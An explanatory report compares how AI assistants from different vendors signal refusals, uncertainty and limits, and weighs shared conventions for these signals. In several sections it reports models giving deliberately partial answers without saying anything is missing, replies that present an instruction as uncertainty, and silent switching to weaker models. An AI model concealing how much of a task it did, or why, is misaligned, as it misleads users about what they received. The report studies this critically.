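# Standardizing how AI systems signal refusal, uncertainty and limits across vendors

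## What do AI systems signal, and what could be shared?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write replies to almost any request. They decline some requests and get some answers wrong. Vendors therefore have them produce signals, which are words, on-screen marks or data showing that a system is declining, is unsure or has reached a limit. Each vendor largely decides the form of these signals for itself. A convention, or shared rule about what a signal looks like or means, would make them alike across vendors. A convention becomes a standard when a recognised body writes it down.

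Suppose a woman looks after her father, who has trouble swallowing. She gives three AI assistants the name of his medicine and asks whether she can crush the tablets into his food. The answer matters because some tablets release their drug slowly, and crushing one delivers the whole dose at once. The first assistant says it can't help with that. The second says crushing them is "probably fine". The third says yes, followed by the small-print notice under all its answers that AI can make mistakes.

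She can't tell from the refusal whether the tablets are dangerous to crush, the assistant has no information about them, or its vendor blocks all medical questions. "Probably" might mean a 60% chance or a 95% chance, or it might be a word the assistant uses in every medical answer. The plain yes is even harder to interpret, because it could rest on solid information or come from an assistant that rarely expresses doubt. The small print doesn't help her decide, because the same text would appear if she had asked for the capital of France.

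Readers cannot take the absence of doubt in an AI system's answer as a sign of accuracy. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from March 2025 in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it appears" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. Models have changed a good deal since then.

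### Refusals, hedges and limit notices

A refusal is a response that withholds what the user asked for, for whatever reason. Whether a response is a refusal depends on what it delivers, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. For this reason, *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 replies by 16 models to harmful prompts according to whether each reply carried out the request. About 4% of the replies showed partial compliance, meaning they delivered only part of what the prompt asked for. If such a reply doesn't admit that something is missing, the user has no signal of it.

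A hedge is a word or phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I think". Many hedges, such as "likely", are also probability words, which express how probable something is. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge for reasons unrelated to probability, such as to be polite to a superior or to avoid blame if they are wrong. Language models learn from human writing, and their word choice also varies with the conversation and with the training that makes them helpful. So a hedge in a model's answer doesn't necessarily reflect doubt about that answer.

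A limit notice states what a system cannot do, what it cannot access or what people should not rely on it for. The small print in the example is the most general kind. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that a vendor places ahead of a conversation. It tells Claude to say it doesn't know, and to point to the company's support site, if someone asks how many messages they can send or what Claude costs. That notice is more useful because it covers a specific subject and tells the user where to go for help.

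Systems also have limits that they may not announce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains that ChatGPT cuts down conversations that grow too long for the model to process, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see. A notice when this happens would at least prompt the user to repeat anything important.

### Four reasons for declining

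von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, split refusals into those where the model cannot do what the user wants and those where it should not. Each half needs dividing once more, because what the user should sensibly do next differs within it. A system that cannot help either does not know the answer or lacks the means to do the task. A system that should not help either has a rule against it or judges the request itself to be wrong.

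When the system does not know the answer, or is not sure enough of it, the refusal is an abstention, and the natural next step is to try another source. But whether that will help depends on why the system is unsure, which a bare "I don't know" does not explain. Von Recum and colleagues list several kinds of missing information. If the event happened after the model's training data ended, a recent source will do. If the user asked for a repair to a program but forgot to include the code, the user can supply it. If nobody knows the answer, further searching is a waste of time. *From Calibration to Collaboration*, by Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), describes a related case in which two patients have identical symptoms, but one may have the flu and the other an allergy. More training data would not remove that uncertainty.

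In other cases, the task is feasible but the assistant lacks the means to do it, such as a way to open a file, produce an image or reach a website. The user can switch to another tool or do the missing step by hand. If the assistant cannot read a photograph of the medicine box, the daughter can type out the label.

A rule may come from the vendor or from a developer, a business that builds its own product on the vendor's model. A developer might, for example, instruct a shop's customer-service assistant to discuss only the shop. Rewording the question will then rarely help, and the refusal carries no information about the tablets. The daughter should ask a pharmacist or an assistant that works under other rules.

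Finally, the system may refuse because it treats the request as wrong in itself. It may have read her question about tablets in food as a plan to drug someone without his knowledge. She can explain the circumstances if it misread her, but otherwise the refusal is a reason to reconsider the request.

Researchers disagree about whether to separate refusals based on rules from those based on moral judgements. von Recum and colleagues considered a category for ethical considerations but left it out because it overlapped too much with the others. Li and colleagues concede that ethical values shape company policies, but they separate the two by whether the model attributes its refusal to its guidelines or to the act the user requested. This distinction seems useful to a user deciding what to do next, and it is workable up to a point. Two members of Li's team independently labelled 100 responses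 and agreed perfectly on which reason, if any, each refusal gave. However, they were applying their own codebook, and only to responses to harmful prompts. Just 1% of the refusals in the full study cited a lack of ability, and that category combines missing knowledge with missing means, so it is still unclear how reliably people could tell those two apart.

Reasons also combine. A model that cannot make images and may not produce explicit material has two grounds for refusing an explicit image, and von Recum and colleagues gave up on mutually exclusive categories for this reason. A formal scheme by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, helps to show where the ambiguity comes from. It gives each exchange three scores between 0 and 1:

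- *a*(x), how answerable the query x is;
- *c*(x, y), how confident the model is in its draft response y;
- *h*(x, y), how well the query and the draft fit human values.

The system declines if any score is 0 and answers in full if all are 1. Otherwise, a function that the designer chooses combines the scores and sets how much the system holds back. Real products need not follow this idealised design, but they too can base one decision on several tests, and the user sees only the final response unless the system also reports which test failed.

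The reason a system gives may not be the real one. Two examples in the 2025 *Model Spec* differ on whether the assistant should give the real reason. In one, a user asks why the assistant won't write erotica. OpenAI approves a reply that names the company's policy, and it marks a bare apology and refusal as a violation. In the other, a developer has told the assistant to conceal which model it runs on, and OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred". That reply sounds like uncertainty, but it results from the developer's instruction. OpenAI has since replaced that edition with one announced on October 29, 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two texts "philosophically and practically similar" overall. A convention for labeling reasons would be of little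 use without some commitment that the labels are true.

### Calibration, discrimination and reliance

Hedges and probability words, unlike refusals, can be checked against how often a system's answers are right. Suppose a system uses "likely" to mean an 80% chance and attaches the word to 100 answers. If 80 of them are right, the system's confidence matches its accuracy, but if only 55 are right, it is overconfident. Model calibration is how closely confidence and accuracy match.

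User calibration is how closely a reader's confidence in an answer matches the share of such answers that are right. Even if the model's calibration is perfect, she will trust its "likely" answers too much if she takes the word to mean right 95 times in 100, and too little if she takes it to mean 60. A vendor can therefore improve its model's calibration without making its users better informed.

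A well-calibrated signal can also be useless. A system that labels every answer "likely" and gets 80% of them right is well calibrated, but the label doesn't help users find the wrong answers. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second system also gets 80 of 100 answers right. It marks 50 of the 100 "almost certain", of which 49 are right, and the other 50 "doubtful", of which 31 are right. A user who checks only the doubtful answers will find 19 of the 20 errors. A user of the first system who checks 50 answers at random will find about 10.

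Reliance means acting on a system's answer without checking it. Whether this is sensible depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the loss of time and effort from a check that would catch the error. Acting at once makes sense when (1 − *p*) × *L* is smaller than *c*. At *p* = 0.8, that means *L* must be less than five times *c*. Acting on a doubtful film recommendation easily meets this condition. Acting on the answer about crushed tablets does not, since a call to a pharmacist takes a few minutes and an overdose might be fatal.

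Research on uncertainty has concentrated on models rather than their users. Devic and colleagues examined 40 methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty and the 22 test sets used to evaluate at least two of them. They judged that none of the test sets involved decisions in which a mistake would have serious consequences, and they found few studies with human users. They argue that better scores on the usual calibration measures do not necessarily help people decide when to trust a model. Calibration may still be useful, but a standard that specified only calibration would not ensure that users' trust matched the model's reliability.

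### Four layers of agreement

Vendors could agree on signals at four layers: wording, display on screen, machine-readable codes, and the way they measure and report signals.

Vendors that agree on wording might adopt a stock phrase for each reason for declining, or a rule that a system writes "likely" only when its estimated chance of being correct meets a set minimum. An agreement on display would cover the symbol, colour or position that marks an answer as uncertain, regardless of its wording.

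Codes are meant for software. When a program sends a question to a model, it receives text and a stop reason, which is a code for why the model stopped writing. The program has to act on that code by trying again, handing the question to a person, or showing an error message. The text may be missing entirely. In 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request, and the response was an error with no message in the model's voice. Later sections cover existing codes and laws.

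Without a shared way to measure abstention, two vendors could each publish an abstention rate but count different things. Take the answer "probably fine". Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, it would count as compliance because it delivers an answer. Wen and colleagues treat any expression of uncertainty as a form of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models hold back on questions they cannot properly answer, uses a language model as the grader. Its grading instructions count "I am not sure" as abstention and exclude a direct answer only if it lacks sufficient caveats, so the result would depend on whether "probably" is a sufficient caveat.

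Vendors can agree on one layer without agreeing on another. Two assistants could send software the same code for "a rule forbids this" even if one apologises to the user at length and the other refuses briefly. Vendors could also report error rates by a common method while keeping their own vocabularies. But agreement on one layer can be less useful without agreement on another. A common symbol for "unsure" would carry little information if one system showed it below 90% confidence and another below 50%.

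### For and against shared conventions

People move between assistants, and often use one inside another company's product without knowing whose model it is. With shared conventions, they could learn what a signal means once and apply that knowledge everywhere. A standard way of giving the reason for a refusal would direct users to the right next step, and a standard mark of uncertainty would show them which answers to check first. Developers could write one piece of software to handle refusals from any vendor. Buyers and regulators could compare systems on equal terms, and a vendor whose assistant accurately flagged uncertainty would no longer look worse than a rival whose assistant did not.

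However, identical signals may suggest identical reliability. If "likely" means 80% in one system and 60% in another, the shared word hides a difference that users might have noticed if the systems used different words. People also tend to notice a phrase less when they see it repeatedly, an effect called habituation. Stating the reason for a refusal can help people get around the rule behind it, so vendors have reason to keep some explanations vague. The right signal may also depend on the setting, since a child doing homework and a nurse checking a dose need doubt expressed differently. If vendors agreed on a poor convention, lock-in could preserve it, because products, help pages and user habits would have adapted to it and no single party would be willing to take on the work of changing it.

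## How much do today's systems differ?

Models from different vendors differ widely in how they refuse and in how often they attach medical disclaimers. They differ less in how they interpret probability words, although a model can interpret "likely" much as people do and still use it for answers that are often wrong. Researchers took most of these measurements through application programming interfaces (APIs), which vendors provide for software. Models queried this way run without the standing instructions and small print of a vendor's own app, so people who use the apps may see something different.

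### Refusals

Li and colleagues studied how models refuse as well as how often. They assembled 200 harmful prompts, 132 from a test set for refusals and 68 from real conversations with chatbots. The prompts cover 14 categories of harm, from defamation to violent crime, with at least ten in each. They gave every prompt to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem before it replies. Four of the 16 are other models on the list with this mode switched on, so the study compares 12 distinct models.

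The coding scheme has three layers. The first records compliance, and only replies that deliver nothing the prompt asked for go on to the other two. The second records the reason given for refusing: none, a lack of ability, the vendor's policy, or the wrongness of the request. If a reply gives several reasons, the one closest to the words of refusal counts. "As an AI, I cannot fulfill this request" counts as a refusal without a reason, since being an AI doesn't explain why the system refused this particular request. The third layer records the manner of the refusal: whether it is explicit or implied, and which of 11 features come with it, such as an apology, criticism of the request or a safer alternative.

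The two people who labelled 100 replies by hand agreed almost as well on manner as they had on compliance and reasons. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then coded all 3,200 replies using the same codebook. It matched the humans' final labels for compliance on 95 of the 100 replies, and for the reason on 72 of the 77 refusals. On manner, it agreed with them 97% of the time about apologies but only about 80% of the time about whether a refusal recommended a better course of action, so the figures for apologies are more reliable than those for advice. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a second judge on the 100 replies, mostly agreed with GPT-5.5, which makes it less likely that using an OpenAI judge biased the results.

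Together, the models refused 77% of the prompts. Of those refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. Three older models (GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1) produced more than two thirds of the refusals that gave no reason. Without those three, the share giving no reason drops to 9% and the share citing ethics rises to 84%. The table shows eight of the models, all without reasoning mode. Its percentages are calculated from the counts Li and colleagues published.

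| Model | No reason | Policy | Ethics | Apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 92% | 0% | 8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3 (OpenAI) | 9% | 3% | 87% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 (Anthropic) | 1% | 6% | 89% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 4% | 4% | 92% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 5% | 21% | 75% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 10% | 13% | 77% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 77% | 3% | 21% | 0% |
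| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 18% | 6% | 75% | 61% |

GPT-4o almost never gives a reason for refusing, while Claude Opus 4.6 explains nine in ten of its refusals by calling the request itself wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro cites its own rules more often than any other model in the study. It mentions that it is an AI in 68% of its refusals, and no other model does so in more than 10%.

Whether a refusal includes an apology depends mostly on which model wrote it. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, both from 2025, in 40%, and models from early 2026 in 0–4%. This decline does not extend to every vendor, since Qwen3-32B still apologised in 61% of its refusals and the two Llama 3.1 models, from 2024, never did. The request also matters somewhat, as apologies were most common in replies about suicide and self-harm.

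Models also differ in what they offer when they refuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied some safer content in 67% of its refusals, whereas GPT-5.3 did so in 39% and more often just offered to help with something else. Between 22% and 34% of refusals by the Qwen3 models left the reader to infer that the model had not fulfilled the request, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. A reader in a hurry could mistake such a reply for an answer. No model softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I may not be able to", so a refusal based on a misreading of the request sounds as firm as one based on a correct reading.

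Models also differ in which requests they refuse. Llama 3.1 8B complied at least partly with 8% of the prompts, and Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode with 38%. GPT-4o refused every prompt in several categories but only 20% of those seeking specialised advice, the category nearest to the question about crushed tablets. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 17% of the prompts about defamation and 92% of those about violent crime. Safety filters sometimes returned an error instead of text, and almost all of these errors came from three vendors' systems. These errors made up 9.5% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and from Grok 4.20, about 3% of those from Anthropic's 2026 models, and none of those from Meta's or Alibaba's.

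Chance does not explain differences this large. When Li and colleagues repeated the collection with 13 of the models and 262 prompts, about half of them new, the rates for the various features of a refusal changed by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Because the study used harmful prompts, few refusals cited inability, so it shows almost nothing about abstention, the kind of refusal a person with an ordinary factual question is most likely to need.

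### Probability words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave 19 models 11 expressions of likelihood, one at a time and with no sentence around them. They asked the models to rate each expression from 0 (it will definitely not happen) to 100 (it definitely will), and repeated each request ten times. They compared the answers with averages that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of how people read the same expressions.

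On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. The human average is misleading here because one group of people reads "possible" as close to zero and another reads it as close to fifty. For the other words, the models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's. For example, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, whereas they would add up to 100 if the two words were symmetric around 50.

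A second test checked whether each model was consistent with itself. The researchers gave a model a number and asked for a word or phrase describing it, then gave the phrase back in a separate query and asked for a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 missed it by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, missed by 27, which is worse than it would have done by answering 50 every time. Gemma4 8B, a small model from Google, used about three different phrases when asked to describe the same number five times. So the large models from OpenAI and Anthropic already have fairly stable and similar vocabularies, and the bigger gap is between large and small models, even those from the same vendor.

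Other work finds a wider gap between models and people. In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, Kejriwal (2026) describes a journal article by his team and says, as an illustration, that a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance where a human reader assumes something closer to 65%. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024), an earlier version of the research, gives measurements for models that are now old. The researchers put 17 expressions into short sentences such as "They will probably launch before us", asked each model how probable the event was, and compared the replies with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from the human median. The model differed reliably from people on 12 of the 17 expressions, but not on "almost certain", "highly likely" or "about even".

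In some cases, the language of the question mattered more than the choice of model. When Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sentences in Chinese, its median for "highly likely" moved by 10 points and its median for "we doubt" by 40. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which may explain much of the second shift. Translating a convention that fixed the meaning of English words would not be enough to make it work in other languages.

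Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report much more extreme numbers. In their compilation of earlier surveys, people took "very likely" to mean about 85% and "likely" about 66%, while the corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 36% and zero. For "almost certain", the figures were 92% for people and 68% for GPT-4o, and for "I think" they were 63% and 71%. On these numbers, GPT-4o is more reliable when it writes "I think" than when it writes "almost certain".

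Most of the conflict between these results arises because the teams measured different things. Petridis and colleagues and Tang and colleagues tested models' knowledge of vocabulary by asking them what a word means. Duan and colleagues measured calibration. They had GPT-4o answer science questions and express its doubt with phrases from a list they supplied. They then assigned each phrase a value, scored each answer by the average value of its phrases, and adjusted the values to bring the scores of right answers closer to 1 and those of wrong answers closer to 0. The resulting values describe how GPT-4o's accuracy varied with the phrases it used. Similarly, a weather forecaster could know that "likely" means about 70% and still call rain likely before days that mostly turn out dry.

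The zero for "likely" is doubtful, however. It would mean that GPT-4o's answers were always wrong when it used the word. The training set contained only 300 questions from each source, so some phrases must have been rare. To compensate, the method pulls phrases with similar spelling towards similar values, and "likely" is spelled much like "unlikely". Several phrases also get identical values, as "can" and "very likely" do, which suggests that the data were insufficient to distinguish them.

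A sturdier result from the same paper concerns how often a randomly chosen right answer is worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. When Duan and colleagues interpreted each phrase as people do, GPT-4o's wording scored 41% on a set of school mathematics problems, so a reader who trusted its more confident answers there would have done worse than one who ignored the wording. When they used values fitted to GPT-4o itself, the score rose to about 60%. GPT-4o's mathematics result was not typical, since the human meanings did better than guessing in the other seven of the eight combinations of model and subject. Values fitted to one model also worked moderately well on others, with scores between 60% and 72% on science questions.

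Tang and colleagues found a similar gap between how a model reads probability words and how it uses them. They showed GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements, asked about the next one, and had it choose among phrases from "is almost certainly" to "is almost certainly not". GPT-4 beat random choice on all their measures, but it tended to pick the same phrase even as the probability rose. Petridis and colleagues warn, based on their own results, that a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will be more reassured than the model's estimate warrants, because models assign a higher probability to the word than people do. That follows only if a model uses the same scale to choose words as to read them, and the evidence so far, which comes from older models, suggests that it often does not.

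The two teams that did ask about meaning still used different methods. Tang and colleagues tested models from about 2023 and compared them with a single survey instead of an average over 20 studies. They also used whole sentences, so the model's own opinion of a statement could affect the number it gave. Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and colleagues that models assign a higher number to the same phrase when it accompanies a statement they judge to be true, and that this effect is considerably larger in models than in people. Testing words on their own avoids that problem, but in real answers the words appear in sentences.

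### Limit notices

Researchers have counted medical disclaimers more often than any other limit notice. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions of the sort that patients type into search engines, asking each model every question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the reply made clear that the model is not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a suggestion to see a doctor didn't count.

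By that definition, disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the one 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models. The mix of vendors changes from year to year, so the decline within a single vendor is better evidence. OpenAI's rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Vendors also differed widely within the same year. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash attached a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.5%.

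The rate of disclaimers also varied with the subject of the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Across all the models, medicines had the lowest rate of the five subjects, at 2.5%. The daughter with the crushed tablets would have been among the least likely to see a disclaimer, even though a wrong answer about a medicine can do harm within hours.

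Sharma and colleagues ran the same test with mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't fit their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, attached disclaimers to 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of its answers about each of the other two image types. A plain average over the four models is about 10%, which is still a decline but a smaller one, and most of the remaining disclaimers come from one vendor.

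*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures. The study used 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems, each written in three versions, from the perspective of a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. It asked 41 models from eight developers five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. About 11% of the answers carried a disclaimer. The rate was below 2% for 21 of the models and 91% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. About 85% of the answers advised seeing a professional, so most of today's models tell people where to go for help but do not describe their own limits.

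Many of those models also answered differently depending on who seemed to be asking. Clinicians tended to get replies a colleague might give, while lay people got simpler advice with more hedges. It is hard to know what the models were responding to, because the clinician's version used medical shorthand and the patient's version had spelling mistakes and missing apostrophes. Still, two people who describe the same illness to the same model can receive different signals of uncertainty.

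Other studies report disclaimer rates close to 100%. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 99% of responses contained a disclaimer or advice to seek care, and the paper gives this broad definition as a likely reason that earlier counts were so much lower. But definitions can't explain the whole difference. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in children with cerebral palsy, counts only explicit statements that the model cannot give formal medical advice or a diagnosis, which is close to Sharma and colleagues' definition. It found disclaimers in 96.9% of responses from GPT-4o, 76.8% from Gemini and 60.0% from Claude. Sharma and colleagues found rates of 0% to 12% for GPT-4o on mammograms, depending on the version, and higher rates for Gemini than for any other vendor. The ranking of vendors therefore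 changes with the images, the wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

A single model's use of disclaimers can also depend on the type of input. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about low back pain. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet attached a disclaimer to every answer to a written question and to no answer about an image. Each model received only five image questions, so the zero is uncertain, but the rate across all ten models also fell, from 83% for text to 28% for images.

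The decline in disclaimers is a loss only to the extent that they informed people. Sharma and colleagues consider the decline dangerous and want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. In their data on images, disclaimers were somewhat more common when the picture showed cancer or pneumonia, so they carried a little information about risk. They were also rarer in the models that read the images more accurately. But a disclaimer on 91% of a model's answers is little better at distinguishing risky cases from others than one on 1%. Advice to see a professional at least gives people a next step, although it is just as uninformative about risk when a model gives it in nearly every answer.

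A user may also need to know which model wrote the answer. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Unless the product shows the switch, the user gets a poorer answer with no signal that this has happened. OpenAI chose partial disclosure in September 2025, when ChatGPT began moving some emotionally sensitive messages to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it would name the active model if asked, which helps only users who already suspect a change.

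Software gets more information than people do about which model produced an answer, because APIs return the model's name with each response. Flathers and colleagues logged that name for every answer they collected. They had reason to, since only five of their 41 models came with a dated version that they could hold fixed, and developers can update some of the others without notice. A stable name on the screen therefore does not guarantee that the same model is behind it.

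### The vendors' own rules

Systems differ partly because vendors write their own rules for how a model should behave. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution, a long statement of how Claude should act and why. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and published a new version in January 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI agree that a model should not quietly deliver less than the user asked for. Anthropic's constitution treats a deliberately weakened answer that passes for a full effort as a form of dishonesty. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant to do a task as well as it could or make clear where the result fell short. The companies put different weight on giving reasons for a refusal. OpenAI's example about erotica called for a reason, while Anthropic requires Claude to be open about declining but does not always require it to say why. Even where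 a developer has restricted the subjects Claude may discuss, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

The models follow these rules only loosely, judging by the refusals Li and colleagues collected. GPT-5.3 named a policy in 3% of its refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a reason in 96% of its refusals, although Anthropic makes this optional. Anthropic's constitution also lists unrequested moralising as a fault of overcautious assistants, yet Claude Opus 4.6 called the request wrong in 82% of its refusals. This is not necessarily a breach, because all the prompts were harmful, but a reader could not have predicted the behaviour from the document.

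OpenAI's 2025 edition was more specific about uncertainty than Anthropic's constitution. It advised the assistant to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution states that Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but it doesn't rank outcomes. Neither document assigns percentages to words such as "likely".

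Even if every vendor accepted the same ranking of responses, one vendor's model could abstain on questions that another's answers with a "probably", because a ranking doesn't set how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose that a hedged right answer scores one point more than no answer, and a hedged wrong answer scores *k* points less. A model with a chance *p* of being right then scores better on average by answering when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). That threshold is 50% if *k* is 1 and 80% if *k* is 4.

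OpenAI's reorganised edition of October 2026 arranges its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the detailed guidance on style, on the reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic also prefers judgement to fixed rules in its constitution. A model that chooses its words case by case may well serve the user better, but it is harder to hold to standard phrases, so an agreement on wording would go against the direction both companies have taken.

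Written rules explain only part of the variation. Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%, although both come from the same vendor's model family and differ mainly in size.

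## What do users take these signals to mean?

In experiments, people are more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. Hedges make them more careful, but also somewhat less likely to believe correct answers. A label such as "high confidence" shifts their beliefs only slightly.

Researchers measure three outcomes in this work and often discuss them together. Satisfaction is how pleased people are with a response. Trust is how much they say they believe a system, or how willing they are to use it. The third outcome is user calibration, which researchers can measure only if they know which answers were right. A signal can improve one of these and worsen another. Giving a reason makes people more satisfied with an occasional refusal, but it doesn't change how accurate they think the other answers are. A first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" helps people avoid wrong answers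 but makes them less willing to use the system. Matching the hedge to the model's own confidence improves user calibration. None of the experiments below found a signal that improved all three.

### Refusals and the reasons for them

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, compared reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance, with an AI system's responses. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a true and a false answer to each question in advance, and participants saw one of these or a refusal. One group saw no refusals. The other four saw two or four refusals among the 18 responses, with or without a reason. Refusals without a reason read "I'm unable to answer that question". The reason given in the others was that the system had found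 too little or conflicting information. These are reasons for abstention, so the results may not apply to refusals based on a rule.

On a five-point scale, participants rated their satisfaction at about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false answers and between 1.2 and 1.9 for refusals, depending on the group. They rated the accuracy of true answers at about 3.9 and of false ones at about 3.1. They could partly tell the two apart, but still preferred a false answer to a refusal. However, 3.1 is close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that many participants were unsure about the false answers rather than disbelieving them, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be wrong.

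Participants viewed refusing in general much more favourably. After the 18 responses, they gave an average of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that refusing is more ethical than risking false information, and only 3.0 to the statement that they would rather get some answer than none. Although individual refusals annoyed them, their overall opinion of the system did not differ reliably between the five groups.

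Giving reasons raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 in the groups that saw two refusals. In the groups that saw four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Even the best-liked refusals scored a full point below false answers. Which of the two reasons participants read made no difference. These results are weak evidence against telling users why a system declined, because a reason is mainly meant to direct them to a sensible next step, and Nahar and colleagues did not measure what people would do next.

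Participants did not infer from a few refusals that a system answers only when it is sure. They rated the answers of refusing systems as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that never refused. In this experiment they were right, because refusals replaced true and false answers equally often, leaving half of the answers false in every group. People might still learn to trust a system's answers more when its refusals do remove errors, but a vendor can't count on them to do so unprompted.

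Before the test, participants rated themselves on statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain". Those who scored high preferred the system that never refused, by about 0.4 points on the overall rating, and were somewhat worse at telling true answers from false ones. A vendor that reduced refusals to please these users would expose them to more errors, which they are less able than other users to spot.

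### Partial compliance that hides the refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested refusals of requests that might be harmful. They gave 480 people in the United States neutral requests, such as how to recover deleted messages from a phone, and an innocent or malicious motive to imagine. Each participant used seven-point scales to rate eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance. Four complied in full, and the other four were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information, and partial compliance. The averages below are calculated from the study's published regression results.

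| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Participants found refusals much more transparent and somewhat more satisfying when they came with a reason. Half of the replies that each person saw were refusals of some kind, a far higher rate than in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, yet reasons still helped. This may be because each participant saw only one refusal with a reason, and its wording fitted the request. Nahar and colleagues used the same two stock reasons throughout, so participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice. If the results differed because people got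 used to the wording, a convention that prescribed one stock sentence for each reason would lose some of its benefit with use.

Participants liked partial compliance best among the alternatives to a full answer. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, with no statement that anything is missing. These replies told users less because GPT-4o was instructed to leave out specific details. Participants partly noticed this, rating the replies 1.3 points lower than full answers for how far the chatbot had done what they asked. However, they considered these concealed refusals about as transparent as open refusals that included an explanation.

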